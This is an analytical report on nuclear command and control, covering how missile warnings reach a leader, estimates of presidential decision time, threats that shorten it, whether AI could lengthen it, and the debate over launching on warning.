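# Short decision times and fabricated warnings in nuclear command

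## How a missile warning reaches a leader

Nuclear command and control is how a national leader exercises authority over nuclear weapons, by deciding whether to use them and getting the order to the crews who would fire them. In the United States, only the president can give that order. The armed forces use the term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) for the people, sensors, command posts and communication links involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 has to meet two conflicting requirements, which *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as the "always/never" standard: crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever an enemy has already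 destroyed, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order.

Part of the system is used only to watch for attack. It matters most for missiles in silos, because an adversary knows where they are. To fire them before enemy warheads arrive, a president has to launch on warning, which means launching on sensor data alone, before any warhead has exploded and confirmed the attack. Detecting and assessing the attack takes up part of the incoming missile's flight time, and so does sending and carrying out a launch order. The time left for the president to decide, called the decision window, is a matter of minutes.

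Cortino and Murphy see two new threats to this arrangement. Hypersonic glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard leave less time to decide, and an adversary could use AI to corrupt the sensor data. Together, these threats are harder to manage than either alone, because leaders would have less time to check data that are more likely to be false.

### From plume to notification

Strategic Instruction 534-16 is one of the few official accounts of how American crews handle a missile warning. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces, issued it on 26 September 2011. In 2018 it released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research group, under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026), the institute's director, reviews the 111-page instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. He warns that STRATCOM may have since replaced it,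 but judges its main design as relevant now as it was in 2011. The units have changed since then. Under a U.S. Space Force (2022) directive, warning units from that service, which did not exist in 2011, run nearly all the sensors.

When a missile leaves a silo in Russia, its motor burns for the first few minutes, and satellites can detect the infrared light from its plume. The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. Some are in geosynchronous orbits and others are in highly elliptical ones. The Space Force is building their successors. Crews at a control station in Colorado turn the raw detections into reports and send them to command centers, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

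The instruction divides the work into three jobs. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out, from evidence such as the launch site and heading, whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means passing the results to the command centers by computer link or voice. A crew can correctly detect a launch and still misjudge where the missile is going. Hayes quotes an admission that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero.

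Ground radars detect a missile later than satellites do, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. The 2011 instruction places the main radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, and names another, which is in North Dakota. The radars track the missile by bouncing radio waves off it and predict where it will land. Submarines can fire from much closer, which complicates the order of events. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, written for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe a hypothetical combined attack in which satellites report every launch first, coastal radars detect the submarine missiles within minutes, and northern radars detect the land-based missiles several minutes after that.

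### Two-sensor confirmation

The long-standing safeguard in this sequence is two-sensor confirmation, which officials call "dual phenomenology". Under this rule, two kinds of sensor that use different physics should both detect an attack. A false warning would then pass only if both kinds of sensor were wrong, for unrelated reasons. Glare that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, for example, will not produce a radar echo, and orbital debris that looks like a warhead on radar will not have a burning motor.

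Sources differ on what the rule forbids before a second sensor confirms an attack. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. According to *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985), officers take no significant action until a second source verifies the satellite warning, unless one source provides early and substantial evidence. But in the timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), the STRATCOM commander briefs the president before the northern radars detect anything. The timeline is one analyst's estimate, but Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who had studied command systems for decades, and it fits the order in which the sensors work. The likeliest way to reconcile the three accounts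 is that the rule governs when officers treat an attack as confirmed, not when they call the president. If so, a president could be well into the conversation before the second sensor has reported.

Two satellites that view the same plume do not satisfy the two-sensor rule, because both measure heat. Viewing it from different angles does fix its position better than one satellite can, and the instruction asks for this "stereo" coverage in the system that warns troops abroad. Some directions of attack may lack one of the two kinds of cover, since the instruction allows a type of sensor a "green" rating once it covers 75 percent of the threat area. Even where the sensors are independent, the handling of their data may not be. Hart and Goldwater found that in 1980 the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data straight to all the main command posts. Every other sensor sent its data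 only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results, so a fault there could affect everyone who received them.

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is no attack, whatever the cause. A missed attack is a real attack that the warning system or its operators fail to report or believe. The instruction uses narrower terms for the crews who warn troops in the field. A "false report" is one that a crew released although the event did not happen or did not meet the criteria. Failure to release a report that did meet the criteria is a "mission failure". The second label is harsher, which suits a mission for which STRATCOM accepted some loss of accuracy in return for speed.

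A fabricated signal is warning data, or evidence supporting it, that someone or something generated rather than observed. Fabrication can be accidental, as in 1979, when a simulated attack got into NORAD's live computers and showed missiles that didn't exist. Glare that sets off an infrared detector may cause a false alarm, but it isn't a fabricated signal because the detector observed real light. Spoofing is deliberate fabrication meant to make a sensor, a network or a person accept false data as real. Fabricated signals could also contribute to a missed attack, for example through faked evidence that a launch is only a test.

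### The conferences

Before a sensor report can reach the president, officers at the command posts discuss it in a series of conference calls, bringing in more senior people as the threat looks more real. The best public description of this process is still Hart and Goldwater's, from October 1980.

At the lowest level was the missile display conference, a call in which the duty officers compared their information. It ended when the NORAD commander decided whether there was a threat to North America. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 of these calls for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, including changes to the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have been a threat. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference followed. This brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff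 and started the first steps to protect the forces, such as getting aircraft ready to take off. Hart and Goldwater list four in 1979 and 1980. The highest level was the missile attack conference, which would include the president and which nobody had convened by the date of their report.

A White House table from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, shows how a threat assessment conference was to escalate to a missile attack conference. The president was not included in a threat assessment conference, but if NORAD rated its assessment medium or high, the call was to escalate at once, and the senior officer on the line could have the president connected.

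A real launch shows how quickly the warning process could move. On the evening of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Such launches were not unusual, but computers projected possible paths for one missile that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo in the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference began at 9:32 p.m. The bomber and missile command had changed its readiness two minutes earlier, and the president's airborne command post began rolling in the same minute as the call. The conference ended five minutes later because both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil. The system had correctly detected real missiles, but the early projection of their path raised the alarm.

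The conference names have since changed. The 2011 instruction uses "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, and it is hard to tell from outside how closely these match the old levels. There are also no current public figures to compare with those from 1980. Hayes cites a report that crews at the Colorado base see six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and he notes that combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

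According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military advisers give the president details and an assessment of the possible attack, and the STRATCOM commander explains the options for retaliation. Blair describes a less orderly process. Early-warning teams first report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, either the Pentagon center or STRATCOM alerts the president, and staff call whichever advisers they can reach. He writes that some advisers have failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The STRATCOM commander normally describes the threat, explains the possible responses and recommends one. The NORAD commander may sometimes describe the threat instead,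 but only STRATCOM briefs the options. If Blair is right, then in the worst case the president hears the evidence, the options and the advice from a single officer. An order to launch would go to the Pentagon center, where staff check the president's identity by code and transmit the order to the crews.

### Russia and the other nuclear states

The Russian chain starts similarly but ends differently. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The early-warning system generates an alarm and grades it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The General Staff's command center validates the alarm, perhaps after a lower headquarters has evaluated it, and its duty officer sets up a conference call over a dedicated network called Kavkaz. Podvig believes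 that the call has to include the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, and that the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Those on the call have terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" known as Cheget. In the Soviet procedure, they would first send a preliminary command, which was not yet an order to launch. The Soviet Union lacked forward radars like the American ones, so its second sensor would have reported late. Podvig expects the basic arrangement to have lasted but allows that today's procedure may differ.

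Far less is public about China, India and Pakistan. Saltini and colleagues describe China's system as much simpler than the American or Russian one and free of Cold War equipment. India has a political council under the prime minister, supported by an executive council. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also under the prime minister, and a Strategic Plans Division that handles day-to-day nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command centers close to the seat of government, which raises the worry that a single failure could disable the whole system. These descriptions identify who would decide, but not which sensors would warn them, whether a second kind of sensor would have to confirm the warning, or how many people would look at the data before the prime minister did.

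## The minutes available for a decision

Analysts can estimate the decision window by starting with a missile's flight time and subtracting the minutes that each step of the warning and launch process takes.

### Working out the window

In Blair's timeline for a Russian land-based missile, a satellite detects the plume one minute after launch, and the warning teams must report their confidence by minute 4. Staff then spend up to five minutes notifying the president and getting advisers on the line, and the briefing takes another minute. The president has seven minutes to deliberate, from minute 10 to minute 17. Giving the order, proving the president's identity and transmitting the message take until minute 20. Crews need two more minutes to authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five. The last missile leaves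 at minute 27, just as the first Russian warheads may start to land.

In her Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) did a similar calculation for land-based and submarine missiles. By her calculation, the president would have almost no time to decide in a submarine missile attack and much longer in a land-based one. All figures below are in minutes.

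| Step | Blair, land-based missile | Marsh, land-based missile | Marsh, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 (first impact) | 30 | 12 |
| Detection by satellite | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| First assessment | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for radar before the president's time starts | none | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| Final assessment, reaching and briefing the president | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sending the order and launching | 10 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
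| Left for the president | 7 | 14–21 | 0–3 |

Most of the disagreement over land-based missiles comes from the time allowed for human steps. Marsh allows half a minute between radar detection and the start of the president's time, which is hardly enough to get one person to a telephone. She also allows three or six minutes for launching, while Blair allows ten. Her timeline does at least have the president wait for radar confirmation, whereas in Blair's the president may start deliberating before the radars have detected anything. Blair's allowances look more realistic, though his figures are also estimates.

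Other estimates of the president's time range from two minutes to twelve. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, repeat an estimate of at most twelve, but Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three at best. A figure of 20 minutes in Wright and Fetter (2026), *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, covers the whole time between alerting the president and the first detonation, including the time needed to send the order and launch.

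Estimates of launch time also differ partly because they measure different things. Brown and Lewis give two minutes for the launch process of land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. According to a 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In Blair's timeline, the crews' own work also takes two minutes, and the first missile leaves about five minutes after the decision. Adding a couple of minutes for its climb gives roughly the seven minutes in the RAND report. Blair's ten-minute estimate covers the time until the last missile has left.

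For submarine missiles, the time available for a decision depends as much on the target as on the flight time. By Blair's figures, a president has to decide about ten minutes before impact to save the silo missiles, but only about three minutes before impact if the target is Washington, because the order only has to get out of the city. Marsh's example and the Congressional Research Service's rough figure of half the land-based flight time both fall within a range of 12 to 15 minutes. With a flight time in that range, the deadline for saving the silo missiles would pass five to eight minutes before the briefing ended. For a strike on Washington, the president would have two minutes at most after the briefing, and possibly none.

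### The time a leader has and the time a leader believes there is

The time a leader believes is left to decide may match neither the missiles' flight time nor the time actually available. A president who hears at minute 10 that warheads will land in 20 minutes could think there are 20 minutes to decide, when Blair's figures leave seven. A leader can also underestimate the time available. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, points out that a president can take as long as he or she needs. The pressure comes from what the president expects to lose by waiting. A president who thinks the command system is fragile, or doubts he or she will survive the attack, may feel rushed even if most of the country's weapons are safe at sea. Better sensors would not remove that fear, though sturdier communications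 might.

### What shortens the window

Missiles launched from closer to their targets leave much less time for a decision. Marsh writes that Soviet submarines stayed under the Arctic ice cap until the late 1960s and later patrolled regularly near American coasts. By her figures, a missile fired from about 1,000 miles offshore lands 18 minutes sooner than a land-based one, and a launch from 500 miles leaves no decision time. She mainly considered strikes on Washington, command centers and bomber bases, so the immediate threat is to leaders. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, excerpted by the National Security Archive, also discusses submarine missiles striking the silo fields to stop a launch.

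The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about American missiles. In 1983 Anatoly Alexandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, claimed that new medium-range missiles in Western Europe would cut the time for averting a nuclear confrontation from roughly 30 minutes to between five and seven. The claim was political, meant to discourage the deployment, but missiles based that close could plausibly cut the time by more than 20 minutes.

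A missile can also take a lower path from the same launch site. Wright and Fetter compare three ways of attacking Washington from Russia's Vypolzovo missile field, 7,500 kilometers away. On a normal trajectory, the warhead climbs to about 1,370 kilometers and lands after 30 minutes. On a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter, it climbs to about 300 kilometers and lands after 21 minutes, but the missile can carry only 80 percent of its normal payload. The third method is a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into orbit and uses another motor to bring it down before it has circled the Earth. With an orbit at 120 kilometers, the warhead lands 18.5 minutes after launch, but the missile can carry only 45 percent of its normal payload, including the extra motor.

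The depressed trajectory removes nine minutes and the orbital one removes 11.5. With Blair's allowances, a president facing a depressed attack would have eight minutes to get an order out of Washington, but cuts of that size in an attack on the silos would leave one minute or none to save the missiles there. An orbital attack on the silos would also require two or three times as many missiles, because over 10,000 kilometers a missile used this way delivers only a third to a half of its usual warhead mass.

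Flying low also delays detection by radar, the second sensor. Radar can detect a warhead at an altitude of 120 kilometers from perhaps 1,000 kilometers away, instead of the usual 4,000 to 5,000. In Wright and Fetter's timeline for a 20-minute orbital attack, radar detects the attack at minute 15, five minutes later than it would detect an ordinary missile. They write that under current doctrine, the United States can launch its silo missiles on warning only after both satellites and radars have detected the attack. An order at minute 15 could still leave Washington in time, but by Blair's figures the first silo missiles would lift off only as the warheads landed. Wright and Fetter's conclusion that the United States would still have time to launch a response is therefore convincing for an attack on Washington, but much less so for an attack on the silos.

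An orbital weapon disguised as a satellite could remove nearly all the warning. The United States, China and Russia together launched 303 space rockets in 2025, and warning crews usually classify such launches quickly. If they mistook the weapon for a satellite, their first sign of attack would be its motor firing to bring it down. Wright and Fetter calculate that a warhead directly in line with its target could then land in 1.5 minutes from a 120-kilometer orbit, or three minutes from 400 kilometers. Reaching targets off to one side takes up to 7.6 minutes in their examples, which is still less than the ten minutes Blair allows before the president has heard a full briefing.

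This is a threat to leaders and command posts, which five warheads might be enough to destroy, or ten to allow for failures. One space rocket could not carry enough warheads to destroy hundreds of silos, and launching several rockets in quick succession would look suspicious. Countries also customarily announce space launches days in advance, which makes a sudden attack harder to hide. Wright and Fetter think a country would consider the idea only if it already believed a nuclear strike was coming.

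The case that hypersonic gliders leave less time for a decision is weaker than their name suggests. Ordinary long-range warheads are also hypersonic, and a glider loses speed when it levels out in the atmosphere, where drag keeps slowing it. Wright and Fetter's example, released from orbit, takes more than 20 minutes just to glide its full range of over 6,000 kilometers. It saves no flight time, although its low path and ability to turn could leave less time to determine from radar where it is going. Chambers and colleagues expect maneuvering weapons to shorten decision time because warning from sensors would come late, but they don't estimate by how much. Such weapons could be aimed at silos or leaders.

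Cruise missiles are slower but may be worse, because they could leave leaders no time to decide. Blair expects stealthy ones, fired from submarines near the coast, to escape detection for their whole flight. Leaders and command posts would be the most likely targets. The United States once had a program that offered some warning of cruise missiles, but suspended it in 2015.

Damage to sensors can shorten the time for a decision, just as a faster missile can. If the satellites were out of action, the first warning in Blair's timeline would come from radars, 10 to 15 minutes after launch instead of one. That delay of nine to 14 minutes is longer than his whole seven-minute window. Losing the radars would not delay the first warning, but it would remove the confirmation that doctrine requires. Either loss could leave the president unable to launch the silo missiles before impact, and losing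 the satellites would also give leaders less time to escape. An attacker could do this damage with submarine missiles before land-based ones arrived. Chambers and colleagues note that it might also happen earlier, in a conventional war.

Missiles fly between neighboring nuclear states in very little time. A ballistic missile fired for maximum range over a short distance stays up for about √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the roughly 700 kilometers between Islamabad and New Delhi, that is a little over six minutes, plus some time for the motor's burn, or about 24 minutes less than a flight between Russia and the United States. Even by Marsh's fastest figures, nine minutes pass before anyone has time to think. Leaders are the most exposed, since both countries keep their command centers close to the seat of government. Outside help, such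 as the US efforts in spring 2025 that the Congressional Research Service mentions, would have to work before a launch.

### What lengthens the window

The largest gain in warning time so far came from satellites. According to the National Security Archive, the radar network the United States built around 1960 gave about 15 minutes' notice. The warning satellites of the 1970s could detect the launch, which extended the notice to almost the missile's full 30-minute flight. Future satellites can't repeat that improvement, because detection already takes only about a minute. They could still help by tracking low or maneuvering weapons after the motor stops, or by being harder to destroy.

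More warning does not always give leaders more time to decide. Podvig explains that Soviet satellites could provide independent evidence of an attack but could not lengthen the leadership's decision time, because the country had no forward radars to confirm the attack early. If leaders refuse to act on one kind of sensor alone, their decision time starts only when the second kind confirms the attack.

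In Blair's timeline, the longest steps are reaching people, which takes five minutes, and sending the order and launching, which takes ten. Chambers and colleagues recommend training senior advisers, who often have little experience of the process, and keeping the conference links working. They also want the government to watch more closely for signs of an attack before any missile is launched, so that planning can start earlier. They find that this practice has weakened since the Cold War. A visual display, which was in development when they wrote, might help a president understand the situation faster than a voice call would. Moving the president to an aircraft during a crisis would also help, since a strike on Washington would no longer set the deadline.

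### Whether AI buys time

Marsh stated the basic argument for automation in 1985, which is that leaders have more time to decide if computers process warning data faster. Messmer applies this argument to AI in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), writing that a model can recognize patterns faster than a person and analyze the data more comprehensively, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that AI might make warnings more accurate, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks.

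AI that only analyzes warning data can save no more time than that analysis now takes. In Blair's timeline, analyzing the satellite data takes about three minutes. If AI did it instantly and staff called the president at once, the decision window would grow from seven minutes to ten, which would be a real improvement. In Marsh's timeline, the two assessments take only a minute in total, so AI would save less. No software can make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner, and AI that only analyzes warning data can't get advisers to the phone or missiles out of their silos any faster. Three extra minutes also wouldn't save the silo missiles from a close submarine launch, where the deadline passes at least five minutes too early.

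Time saved by an AI system may not give the president longer to decide. In Blair's account, warning teams must report by minute 4. If an AI system finished at minute 2 and the procedure stayed the same, the extra two minutes would go to the analysts, not the president. The analysts might use them to check the system's answer, but Messmer warns that neural networks are hard to explain and that operators may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong answer. Careful checking could take up much of the time saved.

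*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the opposite prediction, that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. The race might even lead states to delegate launch decisions to AI, although the paper says this could make the decisions more rational. A rival's software does not make its missiles fly faster, so the argument about speed applies less to the minutes after a launch than to the hours or days before one, when both sides may be reacting to each other's automated systems. Neither prediction is based on measurements of how officials would use the minutes saved.

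The history of satellite warning is the closest thing to a test of whether time saved by AI would go to deliberation. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, anticipated sensors that could detect a Soviet missile at launch. According to the National Security Archive, he expected the added warning to give the United States time to ready and fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. He valued the extra minutes because they made a faster response possible, and the US later built the option of launching on warning. The time AI saves could also be used to respond faster, unless procedures reserve it for deliberation.

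## Launching on warning and the alternatives

A government can plan to answer a missile attack in one of three ways. It can launch before the incoming missiles land, once nuclear explosions confirm the attack, or after the attack is over.

### Three postures and their names

Under launch on warning, a leader may order a launch based on sensor data alone. Under launch after first detonations, the leader waits until nuclear explosions have confirmed the attack, then launches while it is still arriving. Under retaliation after the attack, also called riding out the attack, the leader waits until the whole attack is over and responds with the forces that survive.

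| Posture | Earliest moment for the order | Evidence by then | Possible result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Before any warhead lands | Sensor data only | A launch at a country that has not attacked |
| Launch after first detonations | While warheads are still landing | Sensor data and at least one nuclear explosion | No launch, unless the evidence of an explosion is also false |
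| Retaliation after the attack | After the last warhead lands | The damage itself | No launch |

US officials usually call their option "launch under attack", which sounds like waiting for an explosion. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents, explains how the term acquired two meanings. In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it in their dictionary of military terms as a launch after warning of a strategic nuclear attack but "prior to first impact", which is the same as launch on warning. Others used it for a launch only after sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Analysts at RAND, a research organization, came close to this second meaning in 1975 with "launch-under-attack assessment", in which the decision would depend partly on confirmed reports of warheads exploding in the United States.

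Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, a paper for a Canadian disarmament network, suspects that American officials have sometimes encouraged the confusion. He writes that military spokespeople have at times denied that the policy is launch on warning and called it launch under attack, as if they would wait for an explosion before launching. He also describes a usage in which launch on warning means acting on one kind of sensor and launch under attack means acting on two. He thinks this distinction is too uncertain to rely on, because if contact with one system failed, there would be great pressure to act on the other alone.

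The Soviet phrase "launch from under attack" meant launching after the first detonations, while the similar American phrase "launch under attack" could mean launching before them.

According to Burr, launch under attack became a separate option in the US nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979. Planners at first assigned only Minuteman silo missiles to it, then added bombers and submarine missiles. Burr could not establish whether the 1979 plan required confirmed explosions before launch. The practice was probably older than the plan. Blair told Burr that the whole force was set up for launch on warning when he was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. Yet in 1970 Gerard Smith, the chief US arms control negotiator, had told his Soviet counterparts that the Defense Secretary hoped no administration would ever adopt such a strategy.

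### Whether the silo missiles would survive

Supporters of keeping the option to launch on warning make five claims. They argue that an attack would destroy the silo missiles and that losing them would weaken deterrence, the effort to discourage an attack by threatening retaliation. They also argue that warning is reliable enough to act on, that a president can decide in time, and that giving up the option would invite attack.

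The claim about the silos is plausible because an attacker knows exactly where they are. By 1971 the Pentagon expected Soviet missiles to threaten the Minuteman force by the mid-1970s, although the intelligence agencies thought it would take longer. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon judged that destroying the silos would take a precisely coordinated attack with hundreds of accurate, high-yield warheads, which it thought only Russia could attempt.

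In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Montoya and Kemp modelled a Russian attack on all 400 American missile silos. They ran 10,000 simulations of each of four versions: one, two or three warheads per silo, and an all-out attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile. The all-out attack used 1,386 warheads, with three on each of 214 silos and four on each of the other 186. The simulations accounted for missile accuracy, blast effects and limits on how far apart one missile's warheads could land. The other assumptions favored Russia: every missile flew correctly, every warhead exploded, and no explosion disrupted later warheads. With one warhead per silo, 205 American missiles survived, give or take nine. After the all-out attack, 102 survived, also give or take nine.

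These numbers depend heavily on the accuracy of the extra warheads. About half the silos survived one warhead each. If every further warhead had the same chance of destroying its silo, independently of the others, the all-out attack would leave about 42 missiles instead of 102. The published figure of 102 makes sense if Russia aims its best warheads first and the later ones are much less accurate. Improving those later warheads would reduce the number of surviving missiles, although even 42 could do terrible damage.

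Montoya and Kemp then ask whether the surviving missiles could do the job planned for the whole force. They count 138 Russian nuclear targets: 126 silos, seven bases for mobile missiles, three for bombers and two for submarines. With two aim points per base and two warheads for each aim point, those targets take 300 of the 400 silo missiles, leaving 100 for leaders, industry and other targets. They reason that Russia would have fired its missiles in an all-out attack, so the 300 would no longer be needed and the 102 survivors could cover the other targets. This slightly overstates how many are no longer needed, because Russia has not used its bombers in this attack and 12 of the 300 warheads are for bomber bases.

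The comparison is weaker for a smaller attack. If Russia fired one warhead at each silo, it would use 400 and keep nearly 1,000 on its ballistic missiles. The United States would have 205 silo missiles left, enough for the 100 other targets but probably not for all the Russian nuclear forces not yet used. The United States would have to use some of its roughly 1,000 deployed submarine warheads for the rest.

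A military planner would most want to launch early against weapons the enemy has not yet fired. In 1964 the Air Force sought 1,200 Minuteman missiles, largely to destroy about 600 "time-urgent" targets, such as bomber bases and missile sites, before the Soviet Union could use them. Launching on warning would not reliably achieve that today. American silo missiles would take about half an hour to reach Russia, and in that time Russia would have its own warning and could fire any weapons it had held back.

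Kadlec (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* that the silo-based missiles are "highly survivable" and set an "impossibly high bar" for an effective attack on US nuclear forces. He did not say whether this assumes launching them before impact. If it doesn't, the main reason for launching them early is weak. Kadlec also warned that adversaries might act together, and a joint Russian and Chinese attack is a harder case than the one Montoya and Kemp modelled.

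### Whether deterrence needs them

Supporters of launching on warning valued it mainly as a way to deter an attack. In 1971 Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, argued that Soviet leaders would see that the Minuteman missiles could launch in time and would give up any thought of striking first. He added that he was not advocating the policy. Harold Brown, who later put the option into the war plan as defense secretary, also wrote in 1971 that the option would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger said that Minuteman missiles alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties if launched on warning.

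Even if an attack destroyed every silo missile, the submarines and bombers would remain, so few attackers could expect to escape retaliation. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president could therefore delay the response, though some analysts regard launch under attack as the preeminent Cold War option.

Montoya and Kemp go further and argue that the option to launch on warning changes the outcome mainly when the alarm is false. An attacker considers how likely retaliation is and how much damage it would do. If the attack is real, they write, the United States will retaliate whether or not it can launch on warning, and its surviving forces can do about as much damage as a launch on warning would. Launching on warning makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely only when no attack is under way. It also can't stop missiles already in flight.

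The argument depends on the United States being able to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Missiles have to survive, but so does someone with authority to order their use, and the order has to get through. David Packard, a senior Pentagon official who left in 1972, feared that the country might be unable to respond to a surprise attack because its control over the weapons was too weak. Nuclear explosions in the air also produce an electromagnetic pulse that can disable communications. If waiting could leave the president unable to give an order, launching early adds something to deterrence however many missiles survive, so silo modelling alone cannot show whether it does.

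A sturdier command system would address this weakness more directly. Kadlec lists new airborne command posts and communications aircraft among the Pentagon's programs. These would protect the ability to retaliate with submarines as well as silo missiles, and they do no harm if an alarm is false. Launching on warning doesn't help if a submarine missile kills the president before the briefing ends. Some supporters of launching on warning also worry that new technology could expose submarines at sea. Montoya and Kemp see no evidence of this and point out that the United States could restore the policy if it happened.

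### Trust in the warning and time to decide

The best argument for the warning system is that two kinds of sensor must agree and that the sensors have improved. In 1969, half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, but a White House analyst expected the new warning satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. Perez thought radar could then give "absolute certainty" about an attack's size, origin and targets.

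Montoya and Kemp point out that neither satellites nor radars can determine whether a warhead is nuclear or armed, so a president would lack this information even with perfect tracking. Russia has flown unarmed test missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also bases silo missiles, so an accidental launch from there could be harmless. Faults can also arise after the sensors have collected their data, as happened with the simulated attack of 1979.

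Phillips shows why the defenders' argument that officers have caught every false alarm so far is only modest comfort. If one alarm a year carries a 1 percent chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one disaster over 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. He chose the 1 percent for illustration, but even at that risk the odds of avoiding disaster would be almost three to one, so 30 years without one cannot show that the risk is small.

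Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, convene the president and advisers, send an order, and launch the bombers on alert and many of the missiles. Burr doubts that the missiles of the day could have launched that quickly. In any case, McNamara seems to have disliked launching on warning. By one witness's account, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if avoiding it required 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

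Today's missiles launch much faster, and the president chooses among prepared options. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2021). The system can probably carry out a launch order in time if the attack comes from land-based missiles. It is much more doubtful that a president can judge the evidence in the seven minutes that Blair allows, and an attack from a nearby submarine may leave no time. If an attacker blinded the satellites first, the president would also have to either break the two-sensor rule or forgo the launch.

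### Whether giving up the option would invite attack

At the 1975 meeting, Kissinger and Pentagon officials wanted Moscow to remain unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in looking irrational on this point. The RAND analysts similarly advised that year building the capability without announcing a policy of using it.

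This is a good argument for uncertainty, but that doesn't require a real willingness to launch. If a president privately decided to wait, Russian planners would still see working sensors and missiles ready to fire, and could not safely assume that the missiles would still be in their silos when Russian warheads arrived. Phillips proposes changing only the standing orders, to forbid any launch before a nuclear explosion is reported. Unlike de-alerting, this would keep the missiles on alert.

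That distinction weakens some official defenses of the present arrangement. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written in 2025 before he took over STRATCOM, Correll opposed lowering the missiles' alert level. He argued that the widely dispersed silos deter anything short of a full-scale attack. But the silos would do that even if the United States planned to wait, because an attacker would still have to hit all of them.

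An easily reversed order gives a rival little temptation to strike, but it also gives little reassurance. Russia could not be sure that the United States would wait, and might keep its own forces ready to launch early. But the main benefit, protection from an American false alarm, doesn't depend on Russian trust. Three former STRATCOM commanders, George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have argued for abandoning launch under attack.

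### Waiting for the first explosion

A false warning becomes evident when the predicted impact time passes and nothing explodes. But if the attack is real, waiting that long may mean that some missiles are destroyed before they can launch. If the president decided to launch as soon as the first land-based warhead exploded, at minute 27 of Blair's timeline, the silo missiles would leave between minutes 32 and 37, in the middle of the attack.

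A combined attack could provide confirmation sooner. In 1971 a government advisory committee considered a Soviet attack using submarine missiles against bomber bases and land-based missiles against silos. If the Soviet Union fired them all at once, the submarine missiles would land first. If their flight took 12 to 15 minutes, they would explode two to five minutes before Blair's deadline for saving the silo missiles, though this would help only if the president and the communications survived. An attacker could make all the missiles land together by launching the land-based ones first, but that would give more warning to the bombers, which can take off and return if the alarm is false.

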